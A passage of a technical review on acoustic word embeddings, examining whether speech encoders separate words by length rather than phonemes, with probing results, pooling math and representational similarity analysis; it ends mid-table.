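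So if ease explains the correlations with CDI, the number of neighbours can't be the main reason. Longer words would have to lie further from words in general, as in the last column of the table, or have more compact clusters. More compact clusters are plausible because extra sounds make a word more redundant. Slurring one phoneme changes a third of "cat" but only an eighth of "category". The CDI does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

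The differences between the models give the cue explanation some support. All eight encoders learned the same vocabulary, so the long words have the same neighbours for every encoder. If ease were the whole explanation, any model that identifies phonemes well should show a clear correlation. But the convolutional phonologically guided encoder, which learned to output phonemes, has a correlation of 0.039, while the plain autoencoders, which are poor at telling words apart, have correlations above 0.3. This difference is easy to explain if the autoencoders rely on length and the phonologically guided encoder does not.

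The argument is suggestive, but training can also remove an advantage that a word starts with. The contrastive objective does this most directly, by pushing the closest competitors apart. In the convolutional phonologically guided encoder, averaging over many sounds might make the vectors of long words more alike and so offset their being easier, though this is speculation. The convolutional correspondence autoencoder also averages over the word, yet its correlation is 0.376. Neither explanation accounts for all eight values without an additional assumption.

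### Separating predictors that overlap

Abdullah and Klakow's case for reliance on length rests partly on the fact that phoneme count predicts CDI better than information content does. But information content itself grows with phoneme count, so a fair comparison has to show what each predictor contributes when one holds the other constant. The partial correlation estimates this from three ordinary correlations:

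$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the CDI, $y$ is the predictor of interest and $z$ is the predictor held constant. The numerator is the correlation between $x$ and $y$ minus the part expected just because both are related to $z$. The denominator rescales this difference to the variation that $z$ leaves unexplained.

For the recurrent correspondence autoencoder, the correlation with CDI is 0.447 for phoneme count and 0.359 for information content. Abdullah and Klakow do not give the correlation between the two predictors, so it has to be assumed. With an assumed value of 0.9, the partial correlation for phoneme count is

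$$\frac{0.447 - 0.359\cdot0.9}{\sqrt{(1-0.359^2)(1-0.9^2)}} = \frac{0.124}{0.407} \approx 0.30$$

and the one for information content is

$$\frac{0.359 - 0.447\cdot0.9}{\sqrt{(1-0.447^2)(1-0.9^2)}} = \frac{-0.043}{0.390} \approx -0.11$$

If the assumption is right, words with rarer sound sequences are slightly *less* well separated than other words with the same number of phonemes, even though the ordinary correlation between rarity and separation is clearly positive. The result changes under other assumptions.

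| Assumed correlation between the predictors | Partial correlation for phoneme count | Partial correlation for information content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | −0.24 |

The value for phoneme count hardly changes, but the sign for information content depends entirely on an unpublished number. Anyone with the list of training words could calculate that number in minutes.

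Even the stable 0.30 does not favour the cue explanation. Holding information content constant would remove the effect of ease only if information content measured ease well, and it probably doesn't. When Storkel compared words of the same length, the correlation between the probability of a word's sounds and its number of neighbours was only 0.26 or 0.34, depending on how she measured probability. A word can have common sound sequences and few neighbours, or the reverse. The estimates of information content are also noisy, so holding them constant removes only part of the effect of ease, and the rest can appear as an effect of phoneme count. If phoneme count is the better measure of ease, it should predict CDI better than information content does in a model that does not use length.

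Dividing information content by the number of phonemes may not make it independent of word length. Storkel did this with two related measures of sound probability, and they still had correlations of 0.28 and 0.45 with phoneme count, because sounds near the end of a word tend to be more predictable. She removed almost all of the correlation by comparing each word only with words of the same length, subtracting the average for that length and dividing by the standard deviation. The same step would allow a fairer comparison between information content and phoneme count.

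*Vector Space Morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning* (2021), by Chuang, Kang and colleagues, shows how hard it can be to separate a model's measures from length, even when researchers try. Linear discriminative learning uses linear regression to predict a numerical description of a word's meaning from one of its form, and vice versa. Chuang and colleagues trained such a model on 7,349 Mandarin words and used it to predict how long speakers take to say them.

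One of their measures, Distance Travelled, adds up the distances between a word's successive sound sequences in the model's space of meanings. In their simplified English example, which uses pairs of sounds, "trees" has steps of 0.137, 0, 0, 0.143 and 0, for a total of 0.28. Like information content, this sum cannot shrink when a word gets longer. Its correlation with the number of sounds in the Mandarin words was 0.81. A second measure, which reflects how confidently the model places each sound sequence in its position, had a correlation of 0.37.

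Chuang and colleagues knew that their two measures might only reflect word length, so they first predicted duration from frequency and the number of sounds, and then added the measures to the regression. The fit improved substantially, so the measures together capture something that frequency and the number of sounds do not. But the predictors overlapped so much that their individual effects were impossible to interpret. Chuang and colleagues therefore predicted the number of sounds from the two measures, and replaced it in the regression with the part the measures did not explain. Distance Travelled then had a strong effect on duration.

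Because they removed from length whatever it shared with the measures, the regression attributes the shared part to the measures, whereas removing length from the measures would have attributed it to length. Neither choice shows which of the two is responsible for the shared part. The same choice would arise in an analysis of CDI, so the mixed-effects regression that Abdullah and Klakow recommend could narrow down the possibilities but might not settle the question.

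### Data that would decide

The easiest step would be to plot the existing models' average CDI for each phoneme count. A dip at medium lengths would favour the cue explanation, and a steady rise would fit the ease explanation better. A rise would not rule out the use of length, since the U might not be visible for a model that combines length with phonemes. Plotting the distance between words and the distance within words separately would also help, because relying on length should not produce tighter clusters for longer words.

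Individual confusions would be more informative, but counting how often a model confuses words of equal length isn't enough. Words that sound alike usually have similar lengths, so a model that uses only phonemes would make many such errors too. Comparing different kinds of neighbours would be fairer. "Cut" and "scat" are both one phoneme away from "cat", but only "cut" has the same number of phonemes. A model that uses only phonemes should place both kinds of neighbour about equally close on average, whereas one that also uses length should place neighbours with the same number of phonemes closer. The database of Marian and colleagues already lists neighbours by substitution, addition and deletion separately. The comparison would still have to balance the sounds involved, since adding a long vowel changes a recording more than adding a short "t".

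Duration offers another test, because it varies between utterances of the same word while the phonemes stay the same. If a model relies on duration, a slow "cat" should lie closer to another slow "cat" than to a fast one, and closer to "category" than the fast one does. But speaking rate also affects how clearly people pronounce sounds, so these differences may not come from duration alone. Stretching the recordings artificially or comparing only words of equal length addresses the problem more directly.

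Researchers could also follow Vitevitch and colleagues and compare words that match in phoneme count and duration but differ in number of neighbours. Any difference in separation must then come from something other than length. They could do the reverse by comparing words of different lengths that have no neighbours, since many English words of six or more phonemes have none. If CDI keeps rising with phoneme count among these words, the number of neighbours cannot be the reason. The words may still differ in how remote they are from the rest of the vocabulary. Alzahrani describes a score that measures this, the average number of single-phoneme changes needed to reach the 20 closest words. If phoneme count still predicts separation among words with the same score, the ease explanation is much less convincing.

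## Reading length from the embeddings

Abdullah and Klakow cited work on similar autoencoders rather than probing their own vectors for length. The most direct measurements come from Matusevych and colleagues, who tested the embeddings of six languages for both duration and phoneme count.

### Duration and phoneme count in six languages

They trained a separate recurrent correspondence autoencoder for Spanish, Hausa, Croatian, Swedish, Turkish and Mandarin, with about 16 hours of read newspaper text per language. Each encoder turns a word into 130 numbers. They then computed vectors for words from speakers outside the training data, fitted a linear regression to 80% of these vectors, and tested its predictions on the other 20%. The score is

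$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the duration of token $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted duration and $\bar{y}$ the average. Perfect predictions give 1, and guessing the average every time gives 0.

For duration, $R^2$ ranged from 0.85 to 0.91. The typical error is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the standard deviation, so if durations had a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, the predictions would typically be off by 60 to 77 milliseconds. For phoneme count, $R^2$ ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. The standard deviation of phoneme count was lowest in Mandarin (1.6) and highest in Spanish (3.1), so the typical error is somewhere between 0.6 and 1.7 phonemes. Probes this accurate can tell a three-phoneme word from an eight-phoneme word, but often can't tell it from a four-phoneme word.

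Matusevych and colleagues also made an unlearned embedding for comparison, taking ten frames at equal intervals from each word and joining them into a vector of 130 numbers. This discards the number of frames, and both probes did worse on it than on the learned vectors. The encoders' training words all lasted at least half a second and had at least five phonemes, whereas test words averaged from 3.6 phonemes in Mandarin to 6.0 in Turkish. Many test words must therefore have been shorter than any training word, yet the probes still did well overall.

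The results of the two probes are not independent. If a vector contained a word's exact duration and nothing else, the $R^2$ for phoneme count would be the squared correlation between duration and phoneme count. A correlation of 0.84 would give an $R^2$ of 0.71. Matusevych and colleagues do not report this correlation, so duration may account for much of the phoneme count result. The reverse is also possible because, as they point out, "category" takes longer to say than "cat" on average.

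An ABX test on tokens of a single word separated duration from phonemes. A and X come from different speakers, but their durations are within a factor of 1.1. B and X come from the same speaker, but their durations differ by a factor of at least 1.5. If X is a "category" of 700 milliseconds, A could be another speaker's "category" of 680 milliseconds, and B a "category" of 450 milliseconds from the speaker of X. If the embedding of X lies closer to that of A, duration has outweighed the speaker's voice. All three tokens have the same dictionary phonemes, so neither the number nor the identity of the phonemes can favour A or B.

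In the learned vectors, duration mattered more than the speaker. With the downsampled frames, the result was close to 50% in four of the six languages. The test is more relevant to word discrimination than a regression is, because it uses the distances between vectors.

However, the test compares duration only with the speaker's voice, not with phonemes, which matter most for telling words apart. A separate probe recovered speaker identity less well from the learned vectors than from the downsampled frames, so training had already weakened the information about the voice, and even a modest sensitivity to duration might outweigh it. The test also does not isolate duration completely, since speaking rate affects pronunciation too.

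### What a successful probe may be reading

A probe may recover one property through another. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* raises this problem for word identity. If a model distinguishes phonemes well, a probe can usually identify the word from them, even if the model doesn't treat words as units. Likewise, a regression can predict eight phonemes and a long duration from a vector that represents the sounds of "category", whether or not the vector has a separate signal for length.

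Some of the variation in word duration can be predicted from text alone. *Using embeddings to predict spoken word duration and pitch in Mandarin* (2026) predicted the duration of one-syllable words from text embeddings that take account of the surrounding words. Predicted and actual duration had a correlation of 0.366, so the text accounted for about 13% of the variance. The embeddings also predicted speech rate, with a correlation of 0.305. Text embeddings can reflect which words and contexts go with slow or fast speech.

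The 0.85 to 0.91 that Matusevych and colleagues found is far higher, and their ABX test shows some sensitivity to duration within a word. But their description suggests that they split the data by token, so the same words could occur in both the training and test sets. A regression could then learn that vectors resembling those for "category" go with eight phonemes and predict the right number for new tokens of that word. Testing the probe only on word types absent from its training data would make this harder. For duration, one could subtract each word's average and train the probe to predict only the remaining difference between tokens.

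*Letters hide the truth from our eyes* (2026) comes close to this second check by examining 35 pairs of English homophones, different words with the same dictionary pronunciation. It uses spectrograms (pictures of the energy at each frequency over time), resized so that every token has the same number of time steps. Within a pair, neither the phonemes nor the number of time steps can reveal the duration. A regression still explained 52.9% of the variance in duration on average. With text embeddings from the language model GPT-2, it explained 24.2%, compared with 12% when the data were randomly shuffled.

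The sound of a word still carries information about its original duration after rescaling, probably because people do not stretch every part of a word equally when they slow down. The burst of a "t" stays short while the vowel grows, so the burst takes up a smaller share of a slow token after rescaling. A model can infer duration from such differences even if it never receives the number of frames.

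### A network that encodes more duration when it is useful

If training favours properties that help with a task, a network should encode duration more accurately when duration is useful. Stehwien, Schweitzer and Vu (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can Learn Duration for Detecting Pitch Accents*, compared networks trained on six tasks, using nearly five hours of German radio news with 35,347 words and 76,396 syllables. Depending on the task, a network had to detect pitch accents (pitch movements that make a word or syllable stand out in the sentence), detect lexical stress (the emphasis on one syllable of a word), or decide whether an accent was high, falling or rising.

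The network receives six measurements per frame, such as loudness and pitch, for the current word and the words before and after it. None of them is a duration. After the convolutional filters, max pooling keeps only each filter's highest value. Stehwien and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict the duration of the current word or syllable from these values. They also correlated duration with the label the network had to learn.

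| Task | Unit | Correlation of duration with the label | $R^2$ for duration, one maximum per filter | $R^2$ for duration, one maximum per filter and word or syllable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect pitch accents | word | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Detect pitch accents | syllable | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Detect lexical stress | syllable | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Detect pitch accents, stressed syllables only | syllable | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
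| Distinguish high, falling and rising accents | syllable | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Distinguish falling and rising accents | syllable | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Duration is easiest to recover from the embeddings when it correlates most with the label. Accented words are often long, partly because speakers lengthen them and partly because they tend to be nouns and verbs. When the label is whether an accent rises or falls, which is almost unrelated to duration, $R^2$ drops to 0.14.

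The tasks differ in more than the usefulness of duration, which weakens the comparison. One uses words and the others use syllables. The amount of data ranges from 76,396 syllables to about 13,900. The spread of durations also differs, which directly affects $R^2$. A probe with a typical error of 60 milliseconds has an $R^2$ of 0.64 if the standard deviation of the durations is 100 milliseconds, but only 0.15 if it is 65. The standard deviations for the words and the accented syllables in the table could differ by that much.

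An even smaller difference in spread could explain the gap between the syllable tasks. If the probe's error were the same in both cases, a standard deviation 18% smaller for accented syllables than for all syllables would lower $R^2$ from 0.42 to 0.14. This is plausible, since accented syllables tend to be long and so should vary less in length. Stehwien and colleagues do not report the spreads. Their stressed-syllable task counts somewhat against this explanation, because it also leaves out many short syllables but still has an $R^2$ of 0.40.

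One comparison avoids the problem by keeping the task and the data the same. The network receives the three words as a single input, padded with zeros to a fixed size. Each frame normally also includes a position indicator, which is one inside the current word and zero elsewhere. Removing the indicator lowered the $R^2$ for duration from 0.64 to 0.14 and the F1 score for finding accents from 86.8 to 63.4. Moving the zeros from the end of the input to the gaps between words then raised the F1 score to 70.4, presumably because the zeros marked where one word ended and the next began.

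Max pooling could explain the effect of the indicator. The highest of many values tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If the values are independent and normally distributed, the maximum averages 1.9 standard deviations above the mean for 20 values and 2.3 for 60. With the indicator, a filter can respond only to frames of the current word, so its maximum depends on how many frames that word has. Without the indicator, the maximum covers all three words. In a variant that had no indicator but took a separate maximum for each word, the $R^2$ was 0.48 for the previous word, 0.61 for the current one and 0.41 for the next.

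This can't be the whole explanation, since the networks for accent type also had the indicator but encoded little duration. Training seems to determine how much of the available information the filters preserve. Stehwien and colleagues suggest in their abstract that the network uses duration, but in their conclusion they claim only to have evidence that the output *contains* duration, and write that they cannot say how the network learned it.

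### How length gets into a vector of fixed size

How length affects the values of an embedding depends on the model.

An autoencoder's decoder has to reproduce the timing of the sounds, so the vector has to contain some information about timing. To rebuild a slow "cat", the decoder must produce the vowel for many frames before the "t", and to rebuild a fast one it must produce the vowel for fewer. The decoder of a phonologically guided encoder has to stop at the end of the word but does not have to reproduce how long each sound lasts, so the encoder's training favours phoneme count over duration.

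It is less obvious why the correspondence autoencoder would encode the exact duration of its input. The token its decoder has to produce may be faster or slower than the input, so only the word's typical duration helps. Yet Matusevych and colleagues found in their ABX test that the embeddings reflected differences in duration between tokens of the same word. This may be left over from the first stage of training, in which the models spent 15 passes through the data as plain autoencoders before 25 passes on pairs. The recurrent encoder may also accumulate traces of time as it processes the input, without strong pressure from training to remove them.

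Padding can also make an embedding depend on word length. Programs usually process many words at once and fill the shorter ones with zeros up to a common size, such as 100 frames. If the network then averages its output over all 100 frames, speech makes up 20% of the average for a 20-frame word and 60% for a 60-frame word. The direction of the vector then depends on duration unless the network's output for padding is exactly zero. Leaving the padded frames out of the average avoids this.

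Even an average over only the speech frames depends on how many there are. Suppose each frame vector is $z_t = \mu + \varepsilon_t$, where $\mu$ is the mean of all frames and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random deviation with mean zero. The average of $T$ frames is

$$\bar{z} = \mu + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

The expected squared length (squared norm) of this vector is

$$E\|\bar{z}\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{2}{T}\sum_{t} \mu\cdot E[\varepsilon_t] + \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{s,t} E[\varepsilon_s\cdot\varepsilon_t]$$

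The middle term is zero because the deviations have mean zero. If the frames are independent, the last sum contains only the $T$ terms in which $s$ and $t$ are the same frame, and each of these is the total variance $V$, the sum of the variances of all dimensions. This leaves

$$E\|\bar{z}\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{V}{T}$$

With a squared mean of 10 and a total variance of 100, the expected squared norm is 10 + 100/20 = 15 for a word of 20 frames and 10 + 100/60 = 11.7 for a word of 60 frames. The deviations cancel more completely over more frames, so longer words have shorter average vectors.

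In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) found that text embeddings also contain information about sentence length. They averaged the word vectors of each sentence and trained a classifier to predict from the average which of eight ranges the sentence's word count fell into. The classifier was right in 45% to 65% of cases, compared with about 20% for always choosing the most common range. They had not expected an average to contain length. When they replaced every word with a random one, accuracy fell only slightly, so the classifier had not simply learned which words occur in long sentences. The norm of the average decreased with sentence length, which they consider one of the main reasons for the result. With vectors from a recurrent autoencoder, accuracy was higher, at 82% to 87%.

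Neighbouring frames of speech resemble each other. If the deviations of neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.8, those of frames two apart 0.64, and so on, the deviations cancel less, and the term $V/T$ must be multiplied by about 7.0 for 20 frames and 8.3 for 60. The expected squared norms become 45.1 and 23.9, so the effect of length is larger in absolute terms than it would be with independent frames.

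When frames are correlated, the average also depends more on how many different sounds a word contains than on how long it lasts. If a speaker stretched a word so evenly that every frame occurred three times in a row, the average would not change. Adding new sounds, however, gives the deviations more chances to cancel. The trace left by averaging may therefore reflect phoneme count more than duration, although real slow speech also changes the frames themselves.

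Cosine distance ignores the norm but still depends on word length. Averaging more frames shrinks the deviations but not $\mu$, so the vector of a longer word points more nearly in the direction of $\mu$, which is the same for all words. For two words with unrelated sounds and the same number of frames, the cosine similarity is roughly $\|\mu\|^2$ divided by the expected squared norm. The table gives the results for the numbers above.

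| Frames per word | Squared norm, independent frames | Cosine distance, independent frames | Squared norm, correlated frames | Cosine distance, correlated frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.0 | 0.33 | 45.1 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 11.7 | 0.14 | 23.9 | 0.58 |

Two long words lie closer together than two short ones, although the words in each pair share no sounds. Other things being equal, this would give long words a lower category discriminability index, the opposite of what Abdullah and Klakow found. Their convolutional encoders average over frames, and this effect could partly explain why those encoders have lower correlations with phoneme count than the recurrent ones.

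Subtracting the mean frame from every frame makes $\mu$ zero. The expected cosine distance between unrelated words is then about 1 at any length, and only the norm still depends on the number of frames. Sanabria and colleagues normalised HuBERT's frame vectors before averaging them. Length can affect cosine distances between averages more when the mean has not been removed.

### Utterance length in speaker embeddings

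Probes have also detected the length of the whole recording in the fixed-size vectors used to recognise speakers. Wang, Qian and Yu (2025) compared three kinds of these vectors in *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?*, first presented in 2017. They removed silence, sorted recordings into four groups between 1 and 12 seconds, and trained a classifier to predict the group from the vector, where chance was 25%. The classifier did better with the last state of a recurrent network, or with the i-vector, an older statistical embedding, than with an average over frames. The researchers conclude that averaging largely removes information about duration.

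The formula explains why this result seems to contradict Adi and colleagues. At 100 frames per second, a 1-second recording has 100 frames and a 12-second recording has 1,200. With the numbers used above and independent frames, their squared norms would be 11.0 and 10.1, much closer together than the 15 and 11.7 for words of 20 and 60 frames. Adi and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest for short sequences and found that it was. Single words are short, so their averaged vectors may still reflect length even though the result for whole utterances is weak.

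Speaking rate was also easiest to recover from the averaged vectors in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. A classifier using them identified recordings at half, normal and one and a half times normal speed with 95% accuracy, compared with 77% for the recurrent vectors. Distortions from the artificial stretching may explain part of this result. But if an averaged word vector contains both the speaking rate and the phonemes, a probe can estimate duration from the two without a count of frames.

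In *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors*, Raj, Snyder and colleagues (2019) tested a network trained only to identify speakers, which summarises the frames of a recording by their mean and standard deviation. For most recordings, a small neural network could predict the length from the resulting vectors to within half a second. A recording's length should not help identify the speaker, so the vectors seem to contain information that the model doesn't need. The length became harder to predict when the training data also included noisy copies of the recordings.

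Their score is one minus the ratio of the typical error to the standard deviation of the lengths. This is stricter than the percentage of variance explained, which is how they describe it. A score of 0.5 means an error of half a standard deviation and corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.75, so the score isn't directly comparable with the values of Matusevych and colleagues.

The test may also have been too easy. Raj and colleagues made four versions of each of 2,484 recordings by adding noise, music or other speech, then trained the probe on 90% of all the versions and tested it on the other 10%. They do not mention keeping all versions of a recording in the same set. If they split the versions at random, nearly every test item would have had another version of the same recording, with the same length, in the training data. The probe could then have done well by recognising the recording.

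### Word timing on a circle

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, examined how frame vectors change from the beginning of a word to its end. They grouped words by duration and, within each group, averaged all the first frames, all the second frames and so on. They then found the two directions in which these averages varied most. Plotted along these two directions, the averages move around a circle over the course of a word and end almost where they started.

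In HuBERT, the angle grows almost exactly in proportion to how much of the word has passed, with an $R^2$ of 0.983. A frame halfway through a word is about halfway around the circle, whether the word is short or long. The radius of the circle varies with the word's absolute duration.

The same pattern appeared in nine other trained models, including the speech recogniser Whisper and several self-supervised models. Some of the ten models receive only the sound up to the current frame. They can't measure what proportion of a word has passed, because their input doesn't yet include the word's end, so they may have to estimate the proportion from the sounds so far.

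An average over thousands of words can show a pattern that few individual words follow. Naowarat and colleagues therefore tested whether the circle could locate the boundaries of individual words in continuous speech. Their program marks a boundary whenever the frame vectors return to the starting point. With the better of two methods for choosing the plane, it reached an F-score of 64.3% on English audiobooks, counting a boundary as correct if it lay within 20 milliseconds of a true one. An earlier method, which looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring frames, scored 43.9%.

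The comparison gives the circle method an advantage, because choosing its plane required ten hours of speech with known word boundaries, whereas the earlier method needs no such labels. HuBERT's vectors contain the timing information, but finding it requires labelled speech. The circle doesn't seem to represent syllables, even though most English word tokens have only one. A program given the true syllable boundaries marks about a third too many word boundaries, whereas the circle method marks slightly too few.

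The timing of single frames may be lost from the embedding of a whole word. Points spread evenly around a full circle average to its centre, however many there are, so mean pooling removes most of this signal. If the frames covered only 90% of the circle, their average would lie about 11% of the radius from the centre. A recurrent encoder could keep much more. The result for HuBERT shows that its frame vectors contain word timing, but not that duration can be found in their average.

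### Why reading length out does not show that a model uses it

A linear probe can give any direction in the vector as much weight as necessary, but cosine distance can't. Suppose the squared distance between two typical words is 1, and a single dimension that holds duration contributes 0.001 of it. If nothing else affects that dimension, the probe can multiply it by a large number and recover duration perfectly. But deleting the dimension would change the squared distance by only 0.1% and hardly change the ranking of word pairs. A probe can therefore reach an $R^2$ of 0.9 even when duration has almost no effect on word discrimination.

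The ABX test of Matusevych and colleagues rules out this extreme case for their models, because it shows that duration affects the distances. But this effect could be harmful. In the test, the vector for one token of "category" is closer to another speaker's token than to one from the same speaker, because the same speaker's token has a different duration. In the same-different task, two tokens of the same word are harder to recognize as such when their vectors are farther apart. Sensitivity to duration helps only if it separates different words more than it separates tokens of the same word, and the probing studies did not measure whether it does.

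Some of the length information in the embeddings may not come from training. Running the same probe on an untrained network, which has the same structure but random weights, can test this. Any length information the probe finds there must come from the recordings and the way the network processes them. If training adds no further length information, the probe's success is not evidence that the model learned to use length.

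Naowarat and colleagues included this control. The averaged frames of an untrained HuBERT also followed a rough circle, though a flatter one than in the trained models, so HuBERT's structure alone can produce a regular pattern in the averages. An untrained Whisper and a plain frequency analysis of the sound showed no circle. HuBERT did need training to locate the boundaries of individual words. Its F-scores for word boundaries on the development data were between 12.8% and 16.5% before training and between 49.1% and 66.0% after.

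Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and probed them repeatedly during training (*Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, 2026). After only 100 updates, a probe found boundaries between phonemes with an F1 score of 0.65 to 0.68, which rose only to 0.76 and 0.79 for the two models by the end of training. The score for identifying the phonemes rose much more, from 0.18 to 0.76 and 0.83. Counting boundaries gives the number of phonemes without identifying any of them, so phoneme count may be partly readable from a network that has barely been trained.

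Chance probably accounts for a good part of the early boundary score. The test accepts a boundary up to one frame early or late, a window of 60 milliseconds, and the average English phoneme lasts only about 65 milliseconds, according to *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*. A program that marked boundaries at regular intervals without using the sound would often be right.

Matusevych and colleagues compared their encoders with downsampled frames but not with untrained encoders. Downsampling removes the number of frames by design, whereas an untrained recurrent network updates its summary once per frame and may retain some record of how many updates it made. If such a network also reached an $R^2$ of 0.85 for duration, the published values would be due more to the recurrent architecture than to learning words. A much lower $R^2$ would mean that training had strengthened the encoding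 of duration. Even then, the distances between words might depend mainly on the phonemes.

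## Comparing patterns of distance with length as a rival explanation

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), unlike a probe, works directly with the distances between whole embeddings. Neuroscientists use it to test models of the brain by comparing the distances between a brain region's responses to various stimuli with the distances each model predicts (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*).

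For spoken words, the analysis has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every two embeddings. With $n$ tokens there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or about 50 million for 10,000 tokens.
2. For each pair, compute the distance that a hypothesis predicts. If the model represents phonemes, this could be the edit distance, the smallest number of single phonemes one has to replace, add or delete to turn one word into the other. If the model represents length, it could be the difference in phoneme count or duration.
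3. Correlate the two lists of distances.
4. Shuffle the words, so that each embedding goes with the wrong word, and correlate again. Repeat this many times to find out how high the correlation gets by chance.

The fourth step replaces the usual significance test, which assumes independent observations. Pairs of words are not independent because every word belongs to $n-1$ of them. If the embedding of "category" is unusual, all its distances are unusual together. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the p-value for such a test as

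$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data}}{K+1}$$

where $K$ is the number of shuffles. If 4 of 999 shuffles reach the real correlation, $p$ is 5/1000. Since all tokens of a word type have the same dictionary phonemes, the shuffle should keep them together and exchange whole types.

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, deal with the problem differently. When they compare single frames of speech, they use each frame in only one pair, so 10,000 frames give 5,000 distances that have no frame in common. The same method would work with word tokens.

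### Why edit distance contains length

Replacing a phoneme leaves a word's phoneme count unchanged, and adding or deleting one changes it by one. The edit distance between two words is therefore at least the difference in their phoneme counts. For example, turning "cat", which has three phonemes, into any eight-phoneme word takes at least five edits.

The table illustrates the consequences with four words and two invented models. The length reader's distances follow the difference in phoneme count, and the phoneme reader's follow the edit distance, with a little noise in both.

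| Pair | Edit distance | Length difference | Edit distance divided by longer word | Length reader | Phoneme reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| cat, cap | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| dog, cap | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| cat, category | 5 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| dog, category | 7 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| cap, category | 6 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

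Edit distance has a correlation of 0.90 with both length difference and the length reader's distances. Someone who tested only the phoneme hypothesis would therefore conclude that the length reader captures phonology, even though it places "dog" slightly closer to "cat" than it places "cap".

For these six pairs, the correlation of 0.90 between edit distance and length difference has a p-value of 0.25 under shuffling, because 6 of the 24 ways to assign the four words leave "category" in its place, and all 6 give 0.90. A standard test would give a p-value of about 0.014 because it wrongly treats the six pairs as independent observations. With thousands of words, however, a model that encoded only word length would pass the shuffling test easily, so the test can rule out chance as an explanation but not length.

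To separate the hypotheses, one can enter both and compute the partial correlation of each with the model's distances, holding the other constant.

| | Length reader | Phoneme reader |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with edit distance | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Correlation with length difference | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Edit distance, length difference held constant | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Length difference, edit distance held constant | 0.99 | 0.00 |

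The ordinary correlations are high in every case, whereas the partial correlations identify the two models correctly.

A simpler remedy is to divide the edit distance by the phoneme count of the longer word, as Chrupała and colleagues do. In the example, this lowers the correlation with length difference from 0.90 to −0.06. But it also lowers the phoneme reader's correlation from 1.00 to 0.34, because "cat" and "dog" are now further apart than "cat" and "category".

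Division also doesn't always remove the effect of length. The divided distance is at least one minus the ratio of the shorter phoneme count to the longer. This minimum is 0.63 for words of three and eight phonemes, and zero for words of equal length. If "cut" replaces "dog" in the example, the correlation between divided edit distance and length difference is 0.74. Whether division works depends on the vocabulary, so the researcher has to check how strongly the two predictors still correlate.

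Chrupała and colleagues also offer a precedent for holding a rival explanation constant. One of their models learned to match images with spoken captions, and captions of similar images tend to contain similar words. A correlation between the model's distances and phoneme strings might therefore come from the images. They first predicted the phoneme similarities from the image similarities, then added the model's similarities and measured how much the error fell:

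$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{e_{\text{images}} - e_{\text{images + model}}}{e_{\text{images}}}$$

Here $e$ is the sum of squared errors. In the upper layers the error fell substantially, so the images did not account for the whole correlation. The same calculation works with length in place of the images. In the four-word example, predicting edit distance from length difference leaves a squared error of 4.67. Adding the phoneme reader's distances reduces this error by 97%, while adding the length reader's distances doesn't reduce it.

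No published analysis of acoustic word embeddings appears to hold length constant in this way. The partial correlation removes only a linear effect of length. A model whose distances depend on ratios of length, or on duration instead of phoneme count, could keep a positive partial correlation with edit distance without representing any phonemes. Adding duration and a logarithmic length difference as predictors would reduce this risk.

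### Phonological distance in German and Czech

*A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) says it is still an open question what the distances between acoustic word embeddings represent. The most direct evidence comes from *Do Acoustic Word Embeddings Capture Phonological Similarity?* (2021), in which Abdullah, Mosbach and colleagues tested whether words that sound alike lie close together. They trained encoders on 45,886 German and 68,596 Czech word tokens from GlobalPhone, a collection of read speech in many languages, and tested them on another 9,964 German and 11,626 Czech tokens.

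Their measure of phonological distance is an edit distance in which replacing a phoneme adds less to the distance if the two sounds are similar. The German words "sicher" and "Becher" differ in two phonemes, but the two replacements add only 0.263 in total. Inserting or deleting a phoneme always adds 0.5, the most that a replacement can add. The distance between two words is therefore at least half the difference in their phoneme counts. One extra phoneme adds almost twice as much as both differences between "sicher" and "Becher", so length can have more weight than in the plain edit distance.

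For each test token, Abdullah and colleagues ranked all the other tokens twice, once by cosine similarity and once by phonological distance. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The table gives the average $\tau$ along with the MAP on the same-different task.

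| Objective | Encoder | German MAP | German $\tau$ | Czech MAP | Czech $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
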